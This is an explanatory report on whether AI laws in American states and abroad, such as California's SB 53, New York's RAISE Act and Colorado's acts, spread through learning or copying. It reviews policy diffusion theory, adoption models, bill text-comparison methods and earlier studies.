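# Do AI laws spread among states and countries by learning or by copying?

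## What are the ways in which a law can spread?

Between 2023 and 2026, American states and several governments abroad passed laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these laws resemble one another, some down to the wording. Political scientists call the influence of one government's policy choices on another's policy diffusion, and have studied it for decades in policies from state lotteries to smoking bans. It is usually hardest to explain why a government followed another. It may have seen that the law worked, or it may admire the government that passed it, fear losing business, or have a ready-made draft from a lobbyist.

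A New York bill shows how hard it can be to tell learning from copying. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, which set safety and reporting duties for developers of the most powerful AI models. She proposed replacing the entire text with that of a California law, SB 53, with minimal changes, as Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also described the new text as nearly verbatim. California's governor had signed SB 53 about ten weeks earlier, and it had not yet taken effect.

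The usual definition of diffusion does not specify how a law spreads. Gilardi (2016), in *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research*, adapts a definition from earlier work in which diffusion occurs when other jurisdictions' earlier choices systematically affect a government's decisions. One government's adoption of a policy may make another more likely to adopt it, or less likely if the policy goes badly. Gilardi distinguishes diffusion from convergence, in which policies grow more alike whether or not one government influenced another.

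### The four standard routes

Gilardi finds broad agreement on three routes: learning, emulation and competition. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, add coercion.

In this report, a government learns when it adopts, changes or rejects a policy because of evidence about its effects elsewhere. Gilardi gives the example of health insurance for children in low-income American families. States were more likely to imitate the programmes of states that had insured more children while keeping costs low.

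In emulation, a government adopts a law because of the standing of another government that has it. Shipan and Volden call this imitation, and distinguish it from learning by its focus on the actor rather than the action. A child who sees someone touch a hot burner and keeps away from it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated. Small cities imitate when they adopt a larger city's policy in the hope of being as well regarded. Governments can also imitate political allies. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) gives the example of Republican-controlled states that follow one another on voter identification laws and abortion bans.

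Copying means adopting another jurisdiction's law or design without using evidence of how it worked. Emulation is one kind of copying, but a legislature can also copy for practical reasons, for instance because its session ends in a week and a finished text is available. The term is not meant as criticism here. Legislators who read another state's law closely, find its reasoning sound and pass it before any results exist have still copied it, and they may be right to do so if they expect a serious harm soon.

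Competition can spread laws through the movement of money and people. American states have reason to cut welfare benefits if they fear that generous ones will attract claimants from neighbouring states. Competition can also make standards stricter. When California set strict emission standards for cars, manufacturers met them to keep access to a very large market, and other governments then found the same standards easier to adopt. Gilardi reports that the evidence is overwhelmingly against a general race to the bottom. Shipan and Volden add that a neighbour's adoption makes a government's own more likely when uniformity itself is useful, as with infrastructure that has to connect at the border. A state might therefore match another's AI law to spare companies a second set of rules, whatever it thinks of that law.

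Coercion comes mostly from higher levels of government. The threat of losing federal highway money pushed American states to raise their drinking ages. A higher government can also forbid a lower one to act, which is called preemption when federal law overrides state law or state law overrides city law. Both methods have come up in the American debate over AI. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 threatened to restrict broadband funding to states with AI laws and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and the administration later urged Congress to preempt them. As of June 2026, the White House had given no sign of carrying out the threats.

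Some scholars don't count coercion as a way that laws spread. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017), in *Policy Diffusion*, exclude it because, they argue, a government under compulsion is not really responding to another's example. Coercion still belongs in an account of AI laws, because pressure from the federal government could make state laws similar even if no state had considered another's law.

These routes overlap in practice. Shipan and Volden point out that when a neighbouring city bans smoking in restaurants, the ban gives other cities something to learn from, may lead some diners to cross the city boundary, and sets an example.

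### Supplied drafts and separate responses

The standard list covers what influences governments, and Gilardi and Wasserfallen note that researchers usually treat government officials as the main actors. This understates the role of the people who write the text. A model bill is a draft law that a company, advocacy group or association writes for legislators to introduce. If one association takes the same draft to ten states, ten similar bills may follow even though no legislature has studied any other. Lapowsky recalls the technology industry's push for copycat privacy laws across the country. The tobacco industry did something comparable a generation earlier. Shipan and Volden describe its explicit strategy of seeking state laws that blocked strict local smoking rules.

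None of this rules out learning. The Center for the Study of Federalism counts activists, officials and business people among those who can carry policy lessons across state lines. A lobbyist might bring good data along with a draft bill, though the lobbyist chooses which data to bring. Who supplied the text and whether anyone looked at results are therefore separate questions to answer.

Governments may also reach similar laws independently. State lotteries cluster geographically, which could be because neighbours follow each other or because they face similar conditions. States short of money are more likely to want a lottery, and the conditions that lead states to adopt a policy often cluster too. Gilardi warns that researchers with loose theories easily mistake independent decisions for diffusion. This risk is high with AI because the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022 presented every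 legislature with the same technology at the same time.

A common source can also make it look as if one law followed another, when both drew on a third document. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) reports that at least nineteen states had adopted comprehensive privacy laws since California did so in 2018. Many of these laws limit automated decisions in ways that echo an article of the EU's data protection regulation. Two state privacy laws can therefore share a feature because both sets of drafters had the European text in mind.

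### Effects, politics and wording

Scholars often use "learning" more broadly than this. Gilardi lists three kinds of success that a government can observe elsewhere: whether a policy met its goals, how hard it was to implement, and whether it kept political support. In this report, evidence about effects includes experience of the first two from a law in operation. Using the third is political learning, which means learning from the politics of a policy elsewhere, such as opposition, lawsuits and votes.

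Gilardi and Wasserfallen give the example of the Swiss canton of Ticino, which held a popular vote on banning the burqa in a region where almost the only women who wore one were wealthy tourists from the Middle East. The ban won 65.4 percent of the vote. Politicians in other cantons quickly proposed the same ban, and campaigners launched a national initiative. They had learned from Ticino that the ban was popular, but they could not have learned from the vote whether it solved any problem. Similarly, a state that drops a bill after watching another state's law run into lawsuits and industry opposition has learned how the law was received, and perhaps nothing about what the law would have done.

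Text borrowing means that two bills share language, whatever the reason. It can happen when a legislature learns from another state. Its staff might spend a year on that state's accident figures, conclude that its seat-belt law saved lives, and reproduce the statute word for word so that the courts will read it the same way. A legislature can also copy a policy without borrowing text. It might hear that a state it admires has banned some product, ask for no evidence, and have its own lawyers write a ban from scratch. A computer comparing those two statutes might find almost no phrases in common. The match between Hochul's proposal and SB 53 therefore establishes where the words came from, but not why the governor wanted them.

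### States as laboratories

Arguments for letting states make their own laws often rely on the idea that states learn from one another. In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court, dissenting in a case about an Oklahoma law that restricted who could sell ice, wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country. Other states could then adopt what worked. Kohler applies this idea to AI and describes states as regulators of first resort where Congress has been slow to act.

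For a law to spread by learning, states have to try different policies so that their results can be compared. Someone has to measure those results, which requires a law in force and enough time for effects to appear. Legislators elsewhere then have to look at the measurements before they vote, and be willing to drop an idea that failed. Shipan and Volden point out that nobody can learn from a policy that no government has tried, and add that the chance to learn grows as more governments try it and more people live under it.

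Gilardi and Wasserfallen think the classic account of how policies spread is too technocratic. Policymakers filter evidence through ideology, so a conservative government may act on evidence that welfare cuts did not lose votes and ignore evidence that they did. Governments with more resources are better able to use what others have found out. Simple policies with visible consequences spread more easily than complicated ones, which suggests that many AI laws would spread less easily, because they require companies to assess and document risks that outsiders cannot easily see. Gilardi and Wasserfallen conclude that politics usually drives diffusion more than technical evaluation does. Their conclusion is about policies in general, so it gives a reason to suspect that AI laws were copied but does not show that they were.

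### Two families of AI law

Most of the AI laws discussed here belong to one of two families. High-risk AI laws cover AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, credit or housing. Colorado's SB 24-205 of 2024 was the first broad American example. Kohler describes it as placing a duty of care on both developers, who make such systems, and deployers, who use them on customers or job applicants. Colorado has since replaced it. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the new act centres on telling people when such a system is in use, letting them correct wrong data, and offering human review of a decision that went against them.

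A frontier AI law regulates the developers of the most capable general models to address catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large-scale cyberattack. Whether it applies depends on who built the model and how powerful it is, not on what a customer later does with it. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks across the laws of California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Illinois law is the first to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

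Some laws regulate both how AI is used and the models themselves. Connecticut's SB 5 places duties on employers who use automated hiring tools and on frontier developers, and it sets rules on chatbots, according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026). The EU AI Act also regulates both high-risk uses and general-purpose models.

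Few recent American AI bills belong to either family. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies. About 12 percent were high-risk bills and about 3 percent, or about six, were frontier bills. The rest dealt with health care, chatbots, government use and other subjects. Findings about the two families therefore apply to the most ambitious laws and may not hold for a two-page bill on chatbot disclosure.

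The table gives the main American laws and bills, and the EU Act, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Family | Passed or signed | In force | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City Local Law 144 | High-risk (hiring only) | 2021 | 2023 | In force |
| EU AI Act | Both | 2024 | In stages from August 2024 | Partly in force; high-risk duties postponed |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | High-risk | May 2024 | Never; due February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | Replaced |
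| California SB 1047 | Frontier | Passed 2024 | Never | Vetoed |
| Virginia HB 2094 | High-risk | Passed 2025 | Never | Vetoed |
| Connecticut SB 2 | High-risk, later pared back | Senate only, 2025 | Never | Failed |
| Texas HB 149 | Neither; mainly government use | 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
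| Colorado SB 26-189 | High-risk | 14 May 2026 | Duties from 1 January 2027 | Duties not yet in force |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Both | 27 May 2026 | In stages, October 2026 to October 2027 | Partly in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Not yet in force |

Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* dates the governor's signature to 27 May, while Ropes & Gray give 2 June. The law's staggered start dates come from Holland & Knight (2026). The signing dates for California and New York come from IAPP's *The new frontier*, and the date of the New York amendment comes from Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's start date comes from an online reference, Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The later date for Illinois audits comes from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).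 Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay parts of the AI Act. The resulting amendment moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

The column of start dates matters most for the view of states as laboratories. Colorado's first act never governed a decision. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records the changes to its timetable. Of the three state laws on frontier developers, only California's was in effect by December 2026, and it had been in effect for eleven months.

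## How can learning be told apart from copying?

Adoption dates are the easiest evidence to collect about how a law spread, but they reveal little about why it spread. If four neighbouring states pass the same law on AI in hiring, one each year, the dates fit learning, emulation and competition equally well. They also fit four states whose legislators wanted the law regardless of what their neighbours did and passed it at different times.

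Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare the last case to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, model governments that choose policies without knowing in advance how beneficial those policies will be. In one version of the model each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other governments learn from one another's experiments. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently.

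Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Every state began with the worse of two policies and could switch, or switch back, over ten rounds. Adam compared states that judged policies by their own results with states that relied mainly on their neighbours' results. Clusters of adoption were a poor guide to which kind of state had produced them. Reversals were more informative, because states whose policies went back and forth without any change in politics were probably learning from each other. Real governments also reverse themselves after lawsuits or lobbying, so the reasons for a repeal would still need to be checked.

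Researchers' measurements have often failed to separate learning from the other routes. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and counted how often each indicator was used to measure each route. Indicators were used 47 times to measure learning, and only 18 of those uses involved the policy's success. Geographic proximity was used ten times to measure learning and eleven times to measure emulation. A study from this period that reports "learning" may therefore have found only that neighbours adopted similar laws. Maggetti and Gilardi argue that a valid measure of learning must include information on how well the policy worked elsewhere.

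### Adoption models

The standard statistical approach comes from Berry and Berry's (1990) *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, which followed the 48 continental states from 1964, when New Hampshire created the first lottery in the data, to 1986. The data contain one observation per state per year until the state adopts a lottery and drops out. Berry and Berry set out to explain the hazard rate, the probability that a state without a lottery adopts one in a given year.

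Berry and Berry estimated a probit model and mentioned logit as an alternative. A logit version suited to the question of learning could look like this:

log [ h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t)) ] = a(t) + b₁N(i,t) + b₂P(i,t) + b₃S(i,t) + cX(i,t)

Here h(i,t) is the chance that state i adopts in year t, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption. The other terms are:

- a(t), a baseline for each year, which picks up events that affect every state at once, such as the release of ChatGPT
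- N, the share of the state's neighbours that already have the law
- P, the share of states under the same party's control that already have it
- S, the measured success of the law in the states that adopted earlier
- X, the state's own characteristics, such as its wealth or the size of its technology industry

N, P, S and most of the characteristics in X should date from before the vote, so that a state's own decision cannot affect them.

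A positive b₃ would point to learning, because it would mean that states are more likely to adopt the law after it has done well elsewhere and less likely after it has done badly. If b₃ were 0.7, a one-unit rise in measured success would roughly double the odds of adoption, raising a state's chance of adopting in a given year from 3 percent to nearly 6 percent.

A positive b₁ is much harder to interpret. Berry and Berry found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery if more of its neighbours had one, after controlling for state finances, the timing of elections, income, religion and party control. They suggested that a neighbour's lottery might have this effect because it provides information about how lotteries work out, helps politicians justify adoption to voters, and attracts ticket buyers from across the border. A positive b₁ could reflect any or all of these. A positive b₂ is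 ambiguous too, since politicians of the same party may trust each other's evidence, follow each other out of loyalty, or want the same law for their own reasons.

Some researchers have included policy success in their statistical models. *States as Policy Laboratories*, the study behind Gilardi's example of children's health insurance, did so with pairs of states. Gilardi and Füglister (2008) explain the method in *Empirical Modeling of Policy Diffusion in Federal States*. Each observation is a pair of states in one year, with a possible sender and a possible receiver, so the model can include the sender's results directly. The outcome is 1 if the receiver adopts a policy that the sender already had. In their made-up data on Swiss cantons, Zurich changes its policy in 2002 to one that both Geneva and Bern already had, and this one decision counts as imitation in both pairs. Because the data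 record only that policies became more alike, researchers have to infer influence from patterns across many pairs.

For new AI laws, b₃ can rarely be estimated. If no earlier law has taken effect, S has no values. If only one state has a law in effect, every other state sees the same result, so S takes a single value each year and its effect can't be separated from the yearly baseline. A researcher could give the result more weight in states that resemble the adopter, but b₃ would then also measure any tendency to follow similar states regardless of results.

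Adoptions are also scarce. Berry and Berry had more than 850 observations, but fewer than 30, about 3 percent, were adoptions. The three state laws on frontier developers are far too few to separate the effects of neighbours, party and success.

Even where enough data exist, the researcher's measure of success may differ from what legislators believed. The Center for the Study of Federalism says a policy's *perceived* success can drive its spread. Legislators who acted on a misleading report of success would still have been responding to evidence, but S might not capture it.

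When direct measures are missing, Gilardi recommends testing a theory's indirect consequences. One option is a placebo test, which checks for diffusion where the theory predicts none. Researchers who thought that human-trafficking laws spread because traffickers shift to other routes found that the laws spread along road connections between countries. They then checked money-laundering laws, for which roads should not matter, and found that these did not spread that way. A similar test for AI could check whether states that supposedly learned from a neighbour's AI law also follow that neighbour on subjects where it had no results to learn from. If they do, habit or shared politics becomes a more likely explanation.

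### Text comparison

Text is an attractive source of evidence about recent laws because bills are public and computers can compare thousands of them. The simplest common measure is cosine similarity. A program counts how often each word appears in each of two documents, multiplies the two counts for every word, adds up the products, and divides by a number that adjusts for the documents' lengths. The result ranges from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words in the same proportions.

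Take two invented definitions of twelve words each:

- Frontier developer means any company training models costing over ten million dollars
- Frontier developer means a business building models costing over ten million dollars

The two definitions share nine of their twelve words, and neither repeats a word, so the cosine is 9 divided by 12, or 0.75. Their differences hardly affect whether the law applies. Changing only "ten" to "ninety" in the first definition leaves eleven of the twelve words the same, so the cosine is 0.92, higher than for the harmless rewording, although the law would now exempt every company whose models cost between ten and ninety million dollars. In a bill of several thousand words, changing a threshold, or turning a duty into an option by replacing "shall" with "may", would barely affect the score.

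Cosine similarity also ignores word order, so "The state may sue the company" and "The company may sue the state" have a cosine of 1.

Alignment methods deal with this by looking for similar words in a similar order. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) used an algorithm that biologists developed to match genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the pair of passages with the highest total. If a match earns two points and a mismatch loses one, the reworded definition scores 15 against the original and the version with the higher threshold scores 21. The two sentences about suing now score 7 out of a possible 12, so the method detects the reversal. But it still gives "ninety" the same weight as "business", even though "ninety" matters more.

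Much of the text in bills is standard phrasing, such as "is amended by adding a new section to read". Linder and colleagues gave such phrasing less weight by comparing every match with 1,000 randomly chosen matches. The more a match resembled the others, the more they lowered its score.

Fuzzy sentence matching works on smaller units. A program splits both bills into sentences, looks for the closest counterpart of each, and counts a pair as matching if the differences fall below a limit the researcher sets. This helps find a few borrowed sentences in an otherwise different bill. But changing "shall" to "may" takes only four single-character edits, or 2 percent of a 200-character sentence, so under most limits the two sentences would still count as matching.

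Linder and colleagues tested their alignment scores on about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. In one test, they checked whether the scores could predict which bills from different states appeared on the same topic list from the National Conference of State Legislatures, a nonpartisan organisation that assists state lawmakers. Of roughly 490,000 pairs, 6 percent shared a list. Pairs with scores above 100 were very likely to share one (high precision), but most pairs that shared a list scored lower (low recall). On a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, alignment scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06.

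A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score is weak evidence that they don't, because a legislature can copy a policy in its own words.

The other two tests in the study also support text reuse as a measure of similar policy, but they show why it cannot identify a motive. Expected text-reuse scores were about 46 percent higher for pairs of states that earlier diffusion research had linked. But that research inferred the links from the order in which states had adopted past policies, so they are ambiguous in the same way as adoption dates. Linder and colleagues also found that the highest scores were more common when the bills' sponsors were ideologically close. That could happen because like-minded legislators read each other's bills, or because the same advocacy group sent them a draft.

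### Direction and common sources

Comparing two bills gives the same similarity score in either order, so the score cannot show who borrowed from whom. Dates help, but not always, because a bill introduced in March may be based on a draft that circulated the previous autumn, and the state that passes a law first may have taken it from a bill that failed elsewhere.

Common sources are a bigger problem. If State A passes an industry association's model bill in January and State B passes it in June, B will seem to have copied A, even if nobody in B knew about A's law.

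The best way to investigate is to find the model bill and look at how each state changed it. If the model bill has a threshold of ten million dollars, and both states changed it to twenty-five million and added the same odd exemption for weather forecasting, state B probably worked from state A's version. If the two states share only what was already in the model bill, the similarity is no evidence of a link between them. Even shared changes can come from a revised draft that the association sent to both states, so researchers also need the successive versions of the draft.

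Sometimes there is no single source to find. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the public registers in which governments describe the AI systems they use. It checks which of 23 kinds of information each register covers, such as a system's purpose or its risks, and measures the overlap between registers. Pairs of registers adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for pairs adopted further apart, a difference that chance could easily explain.

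Das and Guha say that similarity alone could not establish borrowing in their data. Governments may ask for the same information because they face the same administrative problem, because the same norms are circulating, or because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system. Any list of AI systems, for example, will probably include a column for the system's name. They argue that identifying how a design spread requires evidence of relationships, such as direct use of a template, technical assistance, shared professional networks, or records of how officials made their design choices. They studied registers, but drafters of AI laws also face common problems and have a limited vocabulary.

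### Process tracing

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision from the evidence people left while making it. For a law, that evidence includes successive drafts, hearing transcripts, written testimony, committee reports and interviews. Some bills also have a findings clause, an opening passage where the legislature gives its reasons.

These records are useful mostly for establishing the order of events. Suppose a state requires companies to report serious AI failures within three days. After a year, its regulator publishes figures showing that most reports don't identify a cause, because companies haven't had time to investigate. A second state is considering a bill with the same deadline. A committee hears about the figures in March, and the April draft allows two weeks. This would be fairly strong evidence that the second state learned from the first. The evidence would be weaker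 if a trade group had already asked for two weeks in January, before the figures came out, because the legislature might have made the change for the group and used the figures to justify it.

Hearings can also provide evidence of emulation. Gilardi suggests that when a policy gains acceptance because others have it, the burden of proof shifts from supporters, who had to show that it is a good idea, to opponents, who have to explain why their state should be different. A researcher could look for this shift in legislators' questions. If legislators stop asking whether a rule works and start asking why their state doesn't have it yet, without any new results in between, emulation is a plausible explanation.

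Interviews can fill gaps in the documents, especially about private meetings. Berry and Berry thought surveys of officials could identify real influence if the answers were accurate, but warned that the people responsible may have left and that memories become unreliable. Officials also have reason to present their decisions as careful and well informed. A bill's findings clauses have a similar weakness, because sponsors write them to defend the bill.

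### The five tests

The tests below combine these methods to assess one law at a time. "Outcome evidence" means evidence of how an earlier law worked in practice. Forecasts, opinions about the text and reports of political opposition do not count.

| Test | Expected if lawmakers learned | Expected if lawmakers copied | What the answer cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Was there outcome evidence in time? | Results from an earlier law were available before the vote | The law could pass before any results existed | Whether anyone used the results |
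| Did lawmakers cite it? | Hearings, reports or findings refer to results | They refer to the other state's standing or the need to match it, or give no reason | Silence does not prove that nobody learned; a citation may justify a decision already made |
| Did the text change where it pointed? | Drafters repaired what had worked badly and kept what had worked | They kept the text, or changed it for unrelated reasons | Good results are a reason to keep a text unchanged; lobbying can also produce a repair |
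| Did success and failure get different responses? | Other states adopted laws that worked and avoided or amended those that failed | Laws spread whatever their results | One case is not enough; popularity may have mattered more than effects |
| Who supplied the text? | Drafters drew on evaluations or on people who had run the earlier law | They took most of it from another statute or a model bill | Why lawmakers accepted the text |

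Only the question about timing can settle a case alone, and it can only rule out learning. If an earlier law had produced no results before the vote, nobody could have learned from its effects. Legislators might still have used evidence from an older law on a related subject, so timing has to be checked for each possible source. If results did exist, legislators could have learned from them but may have ignored them.

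Lawmakers may learn from an earlier law's results without citing them. Committee staff may read an evaluation and adjust a draft without mentioning it, or a sponsor may telephone a regulator in another state. Some legislatures also keep poor records of hearings. A lack of citations is stronger evidence against learning when a bill had months of recorded debate, in which its sponsors had every reason to mention good results, than when a few people negotiated the final text in private over a weekend.

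A targeted change to a bill's text is harder to fake than a citation, particularly if it adds costs or delays that the bill's backers did not want. Comparing successes and failures is the closest of the five tests to b₃ in the adoption equation. It also needs the most data, because it requires measured results from several laws that turned out differently. If only one law has results, a researcher can ask a narrower question, which is whether legislators treated its good and bad parts differently.

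All five questions also apply to political learning, with lawsuits, votes and industry opposition in place of evidence about outcomes. Distinguishing political learning from learning about outcomes matters most when a legislature weakens a bill, because the duties it removed may have proved unworkable elsewhere or may only have provoked a lawsuit.

The tests are also biased against finding learning when laws are young. Results take years to appear, so almost any state that acts soon after the first adopter will count as copying, however careful its legislators were. That label is accurate, but it reveals little about whether the legislators would have used results if they had had any. Cases where results existed before the vote are more informative about that, even if there are few.

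## What has research on earlier state laws found?

In 1997 Congress created a programme to insure children in low-income families and let each state design much of its own version. This gave researchers an unusually good chance to see whether governments adopt policies that have worked elsewhere. The states were running variations on one policy at about the same time, and they shared an obvious measure of success, the number of poor children who still had no insurance.

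Craig Volden's *States as Policy Laboratories* examines the changes states made to these programmes between 1998 and 2001. States were more likely to follow successful programmes, and success mattered more when legislatures made the changes than when administrative agencies did. States also tended to follow others with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbours, which makes sense if they wanted to know how a programme would work at home.

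Success also mattered more for changes that cut a programme's costs than for changes that raised them. Legislators may have wanted reassurance that a cheaper programme wouldn't leave more children uninsured. Or they may have wanted to save money anyway and looked for a good example to justify it.

The study recorded only that programmes became more similar, so a state that fixed its programme after poor results at home, without looking elsewhere, could have counted as following the successful states. The study is still probably the best evidence of learning among American states, because it includes a measure of how well the policy worked.

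### City smoking laws

Shipan and Volden compared many more governments but had no such measure. They followed the 675 American cities with at least 50,000 residents from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each one restricted smoking in government buildings, restricted it in restaurants, or limited young people's access to cigarettes. They then estimated the odds that a city without a given law would adopt it in a given year.

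The study measured learning by the share of the state's population that already lived under such local laws. It measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had the law, which for Oakland would be San Francisco. For competition, it compared the city's population with the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law and might attract restaurant customers. For coercion, it recorded whether the state had its own law and whether the state barred cities from passing theirs.

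All four routes made a difference. With all of them in the same model, a rise of ten percentage points in the population covered by local laws was associated with about 38 percent higher odds of adoption. A larger neighbour's adoption raised the odds by about 58 percent. Without the other routes in the model, it seemed to triple the odds, so a study that tested only for imitation would have greatly exaggerated its effect. Preemption, in which a state bars local laws, had the largest effect, lowering the odds that a city would pass one by 94 percent.

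Shipan and Volden also expected the effect of imitation to be short-lived. A city that wants to look like its larger neighbour should act quickly or lose interest, whereas evidence about a law stays useful for years. They therefore repeated the analysis using measures of diffusion from two years earlier. The estimated effect of imitation fell by nearly half and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the effect of learning fell by less than a quarter.

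City size mattered too. Each additional percentage point of the state's population under other cities' laws raised the odds of adoption by 3.2 percent for a city of 50,000 people and 4.7 percent for a city of 500,000. A larger neighbour's example raised the odds by 59 percent for the city of 50,000 and 34 percent for the city of 500,000, and this effect disappeared at around 1.2 million people. Shipan and Volden attribute the stronger learning in large cities to their bigger and more professional governments.

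But Shipan and Volden measured only the opportunity to learn. The number of people living under a law shows how much experience cities could draw on, but not whether they did so or whether the law had worked. A statewide campaign by health advocates could produce the same pattern. Shipan and Volden defend their measure on the grounds that cities rarely repealed these laws and that public health research had found them effective. They accept that it would be harder to tell what cities were learning where evidence of success was limited.

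That condition rules out a similar measure for most AI laws. A measure that counted people from the date of adoption would have counted everyone in Colorado as living under the state's 2024 act, which never took effect.

### Which evidence governments use

*Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) examined cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 mostly wealthy countries, and its results help explain why evidence of learning is so hard to find. The cuts were to the replacement rate, the share of lost wages that unemployment insurance pays. Such cuts are supposed to reduce unemployment, but they are risky for the politicians who make them. In a 1996 survey of 13 of these countries, an average of only 22.5 percent of people wanted lower spending on unemployment benefits.

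Gilardi tested whether a government's chance of cutting benefits depended on what had happened in other countries that made cuts. He paired each government with countries that had cut benefits during their most recent completed electoral term, and used data on how unemployment had changed over that term and whether the governing party had gained or lost votes.

Averaged across all governments, neither the change in the other country's unemployment nor its governing party's gain or loss of votes had a detectable effect. Effects appeared once the model allowed left-wing and right-wing governments to respond differently. A government wholly controlled by left parties was about 7 percentage points more likely to follow a cut if unemployment in the other country had fallen rather than risen. A government wholly controlled by right parties showed no such response to unemployment, but was about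 4 points more likely to follow if the other country's governing party had gained votes rather than lost them.

Gilardi's explanation is that right-wing governments already believed in the cuts and would make them whatever the unemployment figures showed, while left-wing governments doubted the cuts and needed evidence that they worked. In this report's terms, left-wing governments learned from effects and right-wing governments learned from politics. A study that combined the two groups would have found neither pattern.

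Left-wing governments were also less likely to follow cuts that had gone well at the polls, which is harder to explain. Gilardi suggests that governments usually had to decide which result to go by, because only 18.7 percent of the observations had both falling unemployment and a gain in votes.

Even perfectly rational people can disagree after seeing the same evidence if they began with different beliefs. Gilardi illustrates this with Bayesian updating, in which a person's new belief is an average of the old belief and the new evidence, weighted by how certain each is. Suppose a study finds that a tax cut raised revenue by 2 percent. One legislator had expected a loss of 4 percent and gives that belief as much weight as the study:

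(−4 + 2) / 2 = −1

This legislator still expects the tax cut to lose money. A colleague had expected no change, but gives that belief only a quarter of the weight of the study:

(0.25 × 0 + 1 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.6

The colleague now expects a gain. Both have learned from the study, but only the colleague has a new reason to vote for the tax cut. A researcher who looked only at votes would miss the first legislator's change of mind.

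Gilardi's results don't show that governments interpreted the evidence well. Unemployment rises and falls for many reasons unrelated to benefits, so a government that followed a country with falling unemployment may have drawn the wrong lesson. The data show only that one government cut benefits after another did, which Gilardi calls potential imitation.

Experiments can test more directly whether officials want to learn. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2017) described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to American municipal officials and offered them more information. Officials whose ideology predisposed them against a policy were less interested, but their interest rose when the description emphasised that the policy had succeeded or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. The researchers varied the descriptions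 at random, so the officials' existing contacts cannot explain these increases. However, officials who want to read about a policy may not go on to adopt it.

Two things overcame officials' reluctance: a policy's success and its adoption by their own party. Success is a reason to think that the policy works. Adoption by their own party is at most an indirect sign that it works, and is also a reason to think that it is politically safe.

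### Party control

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, studied a much wider range of laws, with 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020 on subjects from guns and abortion to taxes and bicycle helmets. They tested which earlier adopters best predicted the next state to adopt a policy, using a version of the adoption equation described above.

For every state and policy, DellaVigna and Kim compared adoption among similar states with adoption in the country as a whole. Suppose 16 states have a law. If five of them are among a state's 15 nearest states, about what chance would produce, the state scores 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. If ten of them are, it scores 0.998. They calculated similar scores for states with similar populations and economies, states that voted similarly in presidential elections, and states under the same party's control. Because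 all the scores use the same scale, their effects can be compared.

| Similarity to earlier adopters | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Party control of state government | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

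The numbers are coefficients from the model, and larger ones mean that adoption by similar states was a better predictor. The row for party control applies to states where one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. In the 2010s, a state with a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year would have had about a 9 percent chance if its score for party control rose from 0 to 1. The same rise in its score for distance would have raised that chance to about 7 percent.

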